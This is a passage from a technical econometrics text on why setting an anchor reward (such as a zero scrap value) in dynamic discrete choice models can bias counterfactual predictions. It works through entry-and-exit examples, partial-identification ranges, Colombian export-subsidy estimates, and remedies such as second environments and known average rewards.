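The estimates are still useful if the analyst describes them correctly. Assuming a scrap value of zero, for example, adds the cost of delaying a sale to the estimated fixed cost. Suppose a firm must own equipment that it can resell for 80% of the purchase price, and it pays a yearly tax of 2% of the purchase price. With a discount factor of 0.95, delaying the resale by a year costs another 4% of the purchase price, so the estimated fixed cost rises by 6 cents for each extra dollar of equipment. The 6 cents correctly measures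 the yearly cost of owning the equipment, but an analyst who mistook it for the tax would overstate the tax threefold.

### Gao's definitions

Gao's framework allows a precise definition of a normalisation. A model f contains the structural equations and every assumption the analyst maintains. It relates the data X to unobserved random variables U and unknown fixed parameters γ.

- A *modelling equivalent transformation* ψ is a one-to-one mapping of the space of unknowns onto itself that leaves the whole model unchanged: f(X, ψ(U,γ)) = f(X, U, γ) for every (U,γ).
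- Two points in that space are *modelling equivalent* if some such transformation turns one into the other.
- An *equivalence class* consists of all the points that are equivalent to one another. Every point belongs to exactly one class.
- A *normalisation* sends all members of a class to the same member of that class, and sends different classes to different points. In other words, it selects one member from each class.
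- A *counterfactual* is any known function of the unknowns. It is *normalisation-free* if it is constant on every equivalence class.

Gao proves that if a quantity varies within some class, there are true values of the unknowns for which no amount of data can determine it. A quantity must therefore be constant on every class for the data to determine it, but this isn't sufficient, because the data may be uninformative for other reasons.

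In a dynamic choice model with unrestricted rewards, changing the rewards by a potential is a modelling equivalent transformation. Reward functions that differ by a potential therefore belong to the same equivalence class. Exactly one member of each class has an anchor reward of zero, because each potential corresponds to exactly one anchor error. Setting the anchor reward to zero therefore meets Gao's definition of a normalisation, and Kang is right that it excludes no behaviour.

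But Gao also proves that a normalisation never changes the set of answers that the data allow. If members of a class imply different answers to a question, the data still allow all of those answers after the analyst selects one member. Calculating the answer for that member alone produces a single number but no new information.

### Five quantities put to the test

In the entry and exit example, the true model and the two wrong ones belong to the same class. The table compares them for an outsider facing medium demand.

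| Quantity | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 | Constant on every class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Reward from entering minus reward from staying out | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 | No |
| Probability of entering with a flat subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | Yes |
| Probability of entering with a 10% subsidy | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% | No |
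| Probability of trying to enter if half of attempts succeed | 27.5% | 83.4% | 0.0% | No |

One disagreement between models is enough to fail the test. The two passes rely on the earlier proofs, which cover every potential, because agreement among three models isn't enough to establish a pass.

Restrictions on the form of the rewards, such as those that made the predicted response to a new demand process safe, work by shrinking the classes. Gao notes that stronger assumptions generally make more quantities normalisation-free, but the conclusions are then only as credible as those assumptions.

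Adding restrictions can also turn a normalisation into a false assumption. According to Gao, a restriction added after normalising is harmless only if it keeps or excludes whole classes. Requiring a constant entry cost on top of a zero scrap value doesn't do this, and it can rule out the truth if the scrap value varies with demand. Gao cites a similar problem in research on child development, where economists fix the scale of children's skills again in each period. This is harmless if the equation for how skills grow is flexible enough, but some popular equations already determine the scale.

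### What each side has shown

The case for calling the anchor harmless has three steps:

1. For any choice probabilities that the model can produce, exactly one reward function with a zero anchor fits them.
2. A zero anchor therefore excludes no behaviour.
3. If a question has the same answer under every reward function that fits the choices, the one with a zero anchor gives the right answer.

The critics accept all of this and add two steps:

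4. Some questions have different answers under different reward functions that fit the choices.
5. To give a single answer to such a question, the analyst has to assert something about which reward function is true, and setting the anchor to zero does so.

All five statements are correct. The mistake is to conclude that a zero anchor can't affect any prediction because it excludes no behaviour.

Kang and colleagues rightly accept any anchor value for finding a reward compatible with the observed decision rule, but their own goal is to minimise the squared difference between the estimated and true rewards. That difference varies among rewards compatible with the same decision rule, so their goal requires the anchor value to be true, and they accordingly call the anchor assumption strong.

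If a counterfactual changes the transitions, the analyst needs a model of the new transitions and, in general, a true anchor. But methods that recover the reward only up to a potential can correctly predict the response to a flat subsidy, so Kang and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that counterfactual analysis is impossible with such methods.

A study's assumptions aren't always obvious. In the bus study, Rust estimated the cost of replacing an engine but assumed that it was the same at every mileage. That is the assumption that can distort predictions, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues question it. A reader who looked only for a reward set to zero would miss it. Kang describes engine replacement as the anchor, but mistakenly says that the analyst specifies its cost in advance.

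### Known facts about scrap values

Modelling equivalence is narrower than observational equivalence, which requires only that two sets of unknowns imply the same distribution of data. Gao illustrates the difference with a model in which two people become friends if their similarity plus the sociability of each exceeds a random threshold. Subtracting the first person's sociability from everyone's, and twice that amount from every threshold, leaves all the predicted friendships unchanged. But the model assumes that people's sociabilities are independent, and after the subtraction they all depend on the first person's, so the two versions are observationally equivalent but not modelling equivalent.

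Partial knowledge of scrap values can be enough to determine the direction of the response to a subsidy, though not its exact size. In the entry and exit example, suppose the analyst is right that outsiders earn nothing by staying out and that the scrap value doesn't vary with demand. The choices then show only that the entry cost is 0.95 times the scrap value minus 0.5. If sales records show that owners recover between 5 and 15, the entry cost is between 4.25 and 13.75, and a 10% subsidy is worth between 0.43 and 1.38.

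A scrap value of zero is observationally equivalent to the truth, but it is not modelling equivalent once the model includes the sales records. Setting it to zero then contradicts something the analyst knows, so it is no longer a normalisation, and it gives the subsidy the wrong sign. Modelling equivalence is therefore the better standard for this problem, provided the analyst writes the known facts into the model. Gao takes the analyst's model as given, so if the model omits the sales records, a zero scrap value still counts as a legitimate normalisation.

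### When the outside option really pays zero

Sometimes there is a good economic reason to think the anchor reward really is zero. Abbring and Daljord mention Hopenhayn's 1992 model, in which firms can enter freely and value exit at zero. New firms keep entering until the expected profit only just covers the entry cost, so the opportunity to enter is worth nothing. For exit to be worth zero, a firm that leaves must also have nothing to sell. That is plausible for a food stall with rented equipment, but not for a hotel that owns its land.

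Even when there is good reason to set the anchor reward to zero, that reason may apply only to newcomers. In one version of Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's model, a firm has only one chance to enter and can't return after leaving. A newcomer that stays out gets zero, but an incumbent that leaves still receives the scrap value.

For many predictions, the outside option's reward needn't be exactly zero, as long as it doesn't depend on anything the agent's earlier actions could have changed. In Chou's model of whether married women take paid work, the reward from not working depends on the husband's income and the number of young children. Chou predicted how women would respond if husbands' incomes grew more slowly. With the reward from not working set to zero, predicted participation hardly changed, but without that assumption it fell among women with below-median work experience.

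The normalisation probably did not cause this difference, although Chou attributes it to that. In the model as described, a woman's decision to work affects her own experience, not her husband's income or the arrival of children. An error that depends only on his income and the children therefore changes the value of both options equally, even when his income grows more slowly. The difference probably comes from something else, such as sampling error or the other assumptions Chou used in place of the zero. Setting the reward from not working to zero would distort the prediction if that reward depended on the woman's own work history, as unemployment benefits often do.

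Other jobs can create such a dependence. Suppose the anchor action for hospital nurses is to leave, and those who leave work in clinics, where each year of hospital experience permanently adds 1 to annual pay. If an analyst sets the reward from leaving to zero and β is 0.95, the estimated advantage of a year in hospital over leaving is too high by 19, the present value of 1 a year starting next year. The analyst would then mistake better pay in a later job for something that nurses enjoy about hospital work today.

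In studies of land use, the option treated as the outside option may be another business. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* studies farmers who choose between corn and soybeans, and sets the soybean reward to zero even though soybeans earn money. The paper shows that the recovered corn reward then equals this year's advantage of corn over soybeans, plus the discounted gain in next year's soybean reward from having planted corn this year. Suppose corn earns 40 more than soybeans this year, soybeans earn 60 more after corn than after soybeans, and the discount factor is 0.95. The recovered corn reward is then 40 + 0.95 × 60 = 97, of which 57 comes from next year's soybeans.

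Researchers still use "normalisation" for quite different assumptions. *The Cost of Reorganizing Production* (2026), a study of airline outsourcing, gives each airline its own reward on each route and subtracts a fixed cost common to all of them. Adding the same amount to the route rewards and the common cost leaves every total reward unchanged, so setting the common cost to zero only relabels the rewards. The study also sets an inactive airline's reward to zero. This is a substantive assumption, because an airline that leaves a route may be able to use its aircraft elsewhere or give up airport slots that other airlines want. According to the study, its simulated changes in production and ownership don't affect the difference between the route rewards and the common cost. That justifies setting the common cost to zero, but setting the reward for inactivity to zero needs a separate argument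 about what an airline gains when it leaves.

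## Ways to avoid or limit the error

An analyst who can't defend a zero anchor needs other information about the rewards, because the observed choices can't provide it. Possible sources are land and ship prices, rough knowledge of costs, choices made in a second environment, assumptions about how rewards vary between states, and records of average earnings. All of these can be wrong too, and some of the mistakes are as hard to detect as a wrong anchor.

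### Reporting a range

Rough knowledge of costs often narrows the possible predictions to a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops a general way to calculate that range.

The analyst first describes the set of reward functions that could be true. Each must fit the observed choices, so r_a = A_a r_0 + b_a for every action a. Each must also satisfy any restrictions the analyst is willing to defend, for example that costs aren't negative or that profits rise with demand. The method requires these restrictions to be linear in the rewards, which makes the set easy to search.

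The analyst then finds the smallest and largest values of the outcome of interest, such as the change in average welfare, over that set. A computer searches over the rewards and the new choice probabilities together, requiring that the changed rewards imply those probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the outcome varies continuously with the rewards and choices, every value between the smallest and the largest is also possible. Those two values then describe everything that the data and the restrictions imply about the outcome.

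The analyst can also use the earlier condition for a safe prediction, H_a A_a = Ã_a H_0, to find the number of independent directions in which the predicted choices can vary. This number is the rank of the matrix formed by stacking the differences H_a A_a − Ã_a H_0 for all actions. If the rank is zero, the anchor doesn't affect the predicted choices. For the 10% entry subsidy, with anchor errors that don't depend on demand, the only nonzero row is (−0.195, 0.095), so the rank is one and the possible predictions lie along a single curve.

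The last step allows for sampling error. To test a candidate value of the outcome, the analyst finds the rewards that best fit the estimated choices while satisfying the restrictions and producing that value. If the misfit is larger than chance would usually produce, the analyst rejects the value. The confidence interval contains all the values that are not rejected. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples of full size from the data, is unreliable here, so the researchers judge the misfit by repeating the calculation on much smaller samples. They recommend samples of about N^(2/3) firms when the data cover N firms.

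### A range for the entry subsidy

The earlier calculation for the 10% entry subsidy is a simple case. With a scrap value of v, the subsidy is worth −0.05 + 0.095v, so it is worth between 0.425 and 1.375 if v is between 5 and 15. Solving the example again with v = 5 and v = 15 gives the following ranges at medium demand.

| | No subsidy | v = 5 | True value, v = 10 | v = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
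| Size of the subsidy | 0 | 0.425 | 0.9 | 1.375 |
| Outsider enters | 87.5% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Incumbent stays | 80.9% | 76.0% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Outsider's gain in value | 0 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 8.5 |

The largest possible gain is more than three times the smallest. Here the extreme scrap values give the extreme outcomes because all three outcomes move in one direction as the subsidy grows. In other problems the largest effect could occur at an intermediate value, so the general method searches the whole set.

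The range is much wider when the analyst knows less. If the analyst requires only that the entry cost and the fixed cost aren't negative, v can be anything from 0.53 to 120, and the subsidy can be worth from 0 to 11.35.

### How much mild restrictions can achieve

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with a similar firm that earns a profit in its first year. Profit on sales is 2 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. The entry cost is 5, the scrap value 4.5, the fixed cost 0.5 and the discount factor 0.9. The policy pays 20% of the entry cost. They add restrictions in three stages:

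1. Staying out pays zero, the analyst knows the profit on sales, and neither the entry cost nor the fixed cost is negative.
2. An active firm earns at least as much when demand is high as when it is low. The entry cost is at least one year's profit after the fixed cost, and at most the average present value of staying active for ever.
3. The scrap value doesn't vary with demand.

| Long-run change in | True | Stage 1 | Stages 1–2 | Stages 1–3 |
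|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
| Value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

As in the earlier example, the subsidy reduces the time firms spend in the market. The first stage can't rule out an entry cost of zero, in which case the subsidy would have no effect. The second stage establishes the direction of all three effects.

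*Supplement to “Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2024) shows where the limits come from. In this model, the scrap value minus the entry cost equals the log odds of entering minus the log odds of staying. The choices also determine the sum of the scrap value and the present value of all fixed costs. With a constant scrap value v, this gives an entry cost of v + 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.95 − 0.1v. If the fixed cost can't be negative, v is at most 9.5. If the entry cost is at least a year's profit at high demand, v is at least 2.83. Under these limits, the 20% subsidy is worth between 0.67 and 2. Its true worth is 1.

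The common assumption of a zero scrap value falls outside these limits. It implies that a firm pays 0.5 to enter and earns 3.05 in its first year if demand is high. An analyst who accepts the second stage can therefore reject this assumption, even though it fits the choices perfectly.

The second-stage restrictions give a reliable range only if they are true, and one of them, though described as mild, is false in the entry and exit example. It requires the entry cost to be no more than the value of staying active for ever. Staying for ever would earn a firm only 0.28 a year on average, which is worth 5.6 today, but the firm pays 9 to enter because of the later sale. If an analyst imposes this restriction along with the others, the choices imply a scrap value between about 78 and 120, and a 10% subsidy worth between 7 and 11 instead of 0.9. The model still fits every choice, so the mistake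 can't be detected from the data.

### Export subsidies in Colombia

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three export subsidies: 2% of firms' export revenue, 28% of the yearly fixed cost of exporting, and 25% of the cost of starting to export. Das, Roberts and Tybout assumed that a firm gets nothing when it stops exporting, and that entry and fixed costs never vary. They found that the revenue subsidy raised exports most per peso spent and the entry subsidy least.

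The new analysis uses the same data on 64 Colombian knitted-fabric makers from 1981 to 1991 but replaces those assumptions with the three stages of restrictions above. The table shows the long-run gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Restrictions | Revenue subsidy | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 11.63 to 17.12 (10.96 to 19.14) | 6.06 to 13.19 (4.91 to 14.04) |
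| Stages 1–2 | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 11.73 to 13.34 (10.97 to 14.66) | 7.86 to 12.87 (5.73 to 13.98) |
| Stages 1–3 | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 11.92 to 12.61 (11.01 to 13.67) | 8.88 to 9.36 (4.96 to 13.58) |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because the analyst observes export revenue and therefore knows how much the policy adds to the reward. The other two subsidies cover a percentage of a cost that nobody observes, so both the firms' response and the government's bill are uncertain.

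With all three stages, the estimates reproduce the original ranking. Without the third, the fixed-cost and entry-cost ranges overlap, because scrap values might be low when export revenue is high. An entry subsidy would then encourage low-revenue firms to enter and leave repeatedly, while high-revenue firms stayed in the export market longer, so each peso would bring in more revenue. A constant scrap value rules this out. According to the study's introduction, entry subsidies could outperform the other types if scrap values vary. But by the study's estimates, they could outperform only fixed-cost subsidies, because the top of their range, 12.87, is below 15.13.

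Two policies can have overlapping ranges even if one is better under every possible reward function. In the entry and exit example, with v between 5 and 15, a 10% entry subsidy is worth 0.43 to 1.38 and a 5% subsidy is worth 0.21 to 0.69. These ranges overlap, but the 10% subsidy is worth exactly twice as much as the 5% subsidy for every v. To compare two policies, the analyst should calculate the range of the difference in their values.

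Sampling error is a separate problem. Even with all three stages, the confidence intervals for the fixed-cost and entry-cost subsidies overlap heavily, and the researchers acknowledge that a sample of this size leaves much uncertainty.

### Observing the same agent in several environments

A second environment can supply what the first can't. Suppose the analyst observes a firm under transitions P_a and discount factor β, and later under P′_a and β′, and its rewards stay the same. Each set of choices leaves a potential undetermined, Φ in the first environment and Φ′ in the second. But both have to lead to the same rewards, so

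(I − βP_a)Φ = (I − β′P′_a)Φ′ for every action a.

A constant error c in the rewards always satisfies these equations, with Φ = c/(1 − β) and Φ′ = c/(1 − β′). If the equations have no other solution, the two sets of choices identify the rewards up to this constant. To check this, the analyst stacks the blocks [I − βP_a, −(I − β′P′_a)] for all actions into one matrix with 2X columns, where X is the number of states. There is no other solution exactly when the matrix has rank 2X − 1. If the rank is lower, other errors are also possible, and a third environment may rule them out.

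Cao and colleagues showed that two different discount factors, or sufficiently different transitions, can be enough. Two discount factors don't help if actions have no effect on the next state, since the analyst can then find a matching Φ′ for any Φ. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which a known final date is enough, provided the rewards don't change as the date approaches.

The licensing rule in the entry and exit example, under which half of all attempts to enter fail, meets the rank condition if rewards don't depend on demand. Staying out and leaving have the same consequences as before, so their equations require Φ′ = Φ. The equation for entering becomes

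Φ(out) − 0.95 Φ(in) = Φ(out) − 0.95 × [½ Φ(out) + ½ Φ(in)],

which holds only if Φ(in) = Φ(out). An analyst who saw how firms behaved after the rule came in could therefore work out the scrap value.

A second environment reveals an anchor error only if that error would lead to wrong predictions there. A change in the demand process, for example, would not reveal an error in a constant scrap value, because any such value gives the same predictions. Observing firms in a hundred markets with different demand would therefore reveal no more about the scrap value than observing them in one. But it would show whether the analyst can safely predict behaviour in another market of that kind.

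The method fails if the rewards change along with the environment. Suppose the licensing office refunds the entry cost of 9 to rejected firms, but the analyst believes they lose it. The analyst would see about 87%, 82% and 70% of outsiders trying to enter at high, medium and low demand. Those figures are close to the 88%, 83% and 73% that a scrap value of zero would produce with no refund. The analyst would conclude that the scrap value is close to zero, and the data would seem to support this.

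Data from a second environment offer only limited protection against the error. With six states and two actions, two environments supply 12 choice probabilities to estimate 11 unknowns, since the 12 rewards are identified only up to a constant. That leaves one equation to test whether the rewards are the same in both environments. Drawing the second environment's data from different people is riskier, because the analyst has to assume that two groups living under different conditions want the same things.

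### Restrictions on how rewards vary

Many assumptions can take the place of an explicit anchor, such as Rust's assumption that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. A set of restrictions identifies the rewards if it rules out every change of potential. Whether it does depends on the transitions as well as the restrictions.

In an example from *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, a firm's profit on sales depends on one market condition and its costs depend on another, w. The analyst knows the profit but not the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value, and assumes that an outsider earns nothing by staying out. If neither the costs nor the scrap value depends on the condition that drives profit, the analyst can identify the discount factor from the firm's choices, but not the costs. If the fixed and entry costs are also proportional to w,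 the analyst can identify all the costs and the scrap value.

The extra assumption works because of how w changes. In the example, the fixed and entry costs are both 3w, the scrap value is 2w, the discount factor is 0.95 and next year's w averages 1 + 0.5w. Suppose the analyst overstates the scrap value by ew, where e is some number. The estimated entry cost is then too high by ew, which is still proportional to w. But the estimated fixed cost is off by

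−e × [w − 0.95 × (1 + 0.5w)] = 0.95e − 0.525ew.

The term 0.95e doesn't vary with w, so the fixed cost is no longer proportional to w unless e is zero. If next year's w were on average proportional to this year's, the constant term would disappear and the assumption would not identify the scrap value.

The result therefore depends on the fixed cost having no constant part. If the true fixed cost is 0.5 + 3w, proportionality requires 0.5 + 0.95e = 0, so e is −0.53. The analyst would estimate the entry cost at 2.47w instead of 3w and understate a percentage subsidy by 18%. The wrong costs satisfy every restriction and fit the choices exactly, no matter how many values of w the data contain.

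Weaker assumptions, such as profits that rise with demand or costs that rise ever more slowly, give ranges instead of single values. The same study applied one of them to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who choose each year between corn and soybeans. Among those who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that the reward rises with market profitability puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most applied studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. A lower discount factor reduces the total error from a wrong anchor, since an error of 1 in every year adds up to 20 when the factor is 0.95 but only to 5 when it is 0.8. The estimated range still relies on setting the soybean reward to zero as the anchor.

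Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead assume that the reward of each action is a weighted sum of observed variables. The analyst estimates the weights for both actions rather than setting one action's reward to zero. An agent's choice today depends on the difference between today's rewards and on how the choice is expected to change the variables tomorrow. The analyst can separate these two influences if the expected change isn't a weighted sum of today's variables. The analyst can test this rank condition with data.

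The condition fails for variables that today's choice can't affect, such as age, birthplace or a market price. Their weight in the anchor reward remains unknown, but Chou and colleagues show that it can take any value without affecting the other estimates. The condition also fails in the entry and exit example, where the consequences are more serious. Since k is either 0 or 1, any reward that depends on k is a weighted sum of k and a constant, so rewards distorted by a wrong scrap value satisfy the assumption just as the true rewards do.

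When the data end before the agent's last decision, the method also requires the value at the end of the data to be a weighted sum of functions the analyst specifies. Chou and colleagues say this assumption can't be tested. It holds automatically if the data cover the last decision.

### Known average rewards

An analyst may know what an action pays on average across many firms or patients without knowing the reward of any single action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows how to use such averages in place of an anchor. Let ν(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s under some reference decision rule, and suppose the analyst knows the average reward under that rule in every state:

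g(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a).

An anchor is the special case in which ν always picks the same action. The identity V(s) = Q(s,a) − log p(a|s) holds for every action, so it also holds on average over actions. Taking the average under ν and solving for V gives

V = (I − βP_ν)^(−1) (g − Σ_a ν_a log p_a),

where P_ν holds the transition probabilities under the reference rule. The other rewards follow from V in the usual way. If g is off by ε(s), the potential is (I − βP_ν)^(−1) ε, the discounted sum of the errors that the agent would meet by following the reference rule for ever.

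A randomised trial is the best source of such averages. If a hospital assigned treatments at random and recorded how each patient fared, the average outcome for each type of patient would give g, provided the outcome measures what the doctors care about and the analyst converts the average into units of the shock scale. The trial doesn't have to report results for each treatment separately, since the analyst can infer the differences between treatments from the observed choices.

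Ordinary accounts are harder to use because the people in them chose their own actions. Suppose accounts show the average cash flow of all incumbents at medium demand, whether they stayed or sold. Excluding private shocks, the average reward is 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 10 = 2.3. But if the shocks are cash, such as an unusually good offer for the building, firms that received good offers will have sold more often, and recorded cash flow will average 2.8. The difference of 0.49 is the entropy of the choice probabilities in that state, the same quantity that serves as a bonus in maximum-entropy models. An analyst who entered 2.8 as g would count the shocks twice, once in g and once in the log term of the formula for V. If the accounts include all the shocks, the analyst should drop the log term and calculate V as the present value of recorded cash flows.

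### Trying several anchors

Re-estimating a model under different assumptions is a common check, and some studies already do this for the discount factor. Checking the anchor doesn't require re-estimation if the rewards are otherwise unrestricted. Adding δ to the anchor reward and A_a δ to the reward of every other action gives another set of rewards that fits the choices, so the analyst only has to repeat the counterfactual.

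Predictions can agree across a few anchors and still be wrong, though. Suppose the analyst simulates the experiment that makes all three levels of demand equally likely, with scrap values of 0, 5, 10 and 15. The four predictions will be identical, but they will be wrong if the true scrap value varies with demand. Each scrap value the analyst tried is the same at every level of demand, so the comparison only tests for an error that is also the same at every level. Trying an anchor that varied with demand would have exposed the problem.

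For changes of the form r̃_a = H_a r_a + g_a, the analyst can make the check complete by changing the anchor reward in one state at a time. If every predicted choice probability stays the same in all of these runs, no anchor error can affect the predicted choices. This works because any anchor error is a sum of single-state errors, and the mismatch it causes, H_a A_a δ − Ã_a H_0 δ, is the sum of the mismatches those errors cause. The firm example needs six runs. Welfare can still depend on the anchor even when the predicted choices don't.

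When a prediction depends on the anchor, researchers can usefully report how wrong the anchor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the entry and exit example, the 10% subsidy encourages entry as long as the scrap value is above 0.53. A reader who knows that firms sell their buildings for several times that amount can accept the direction of the effect without knowing the exact price.

### The wrong shock distribution

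None of these remedies corrects a wrong assumption about the private shocks. Unlike a wrong anchor, that mistake distorts the inferred differences in long-run value.

Suppose the difference between the two actions' shocks is really normally distributed, with the same variance as in the logit model. An incumbent facing low demand stays active with probability 0.48%. The logit formula implies that staying is worth 5.3 less than leaving, while the normal distribution implies 4.7 less. At medium demand, an outsider enters with probability 87.5%, which implies an advantage of entering of 1.9 under the logit formula and 2.1 under the normal distribution. A correct scrap value would not remove either discrepancy. The distribution also affects predictions that anchor errors do not, such as the response to a flat subsidy, because it determines how strongly choices react to a given change in reward.

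Uncertainty about the rewards and uncertainty about the shock distribution call for different checks. Kalouptsidi and colleagues vary the rewards and hold the distribution fixed. They regard a method by Christensen and Connault as a complement to their own. It keeps the rest of the model and measures how far a prediction can move as the shock distribution departs from the assumed one. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show how to vary the rewards, the discount factor and the shock distribution together, but the analyst has to decide in advance which discount factors and distributions to allow, the calculation takes longer, and the resulting ranges are wider.
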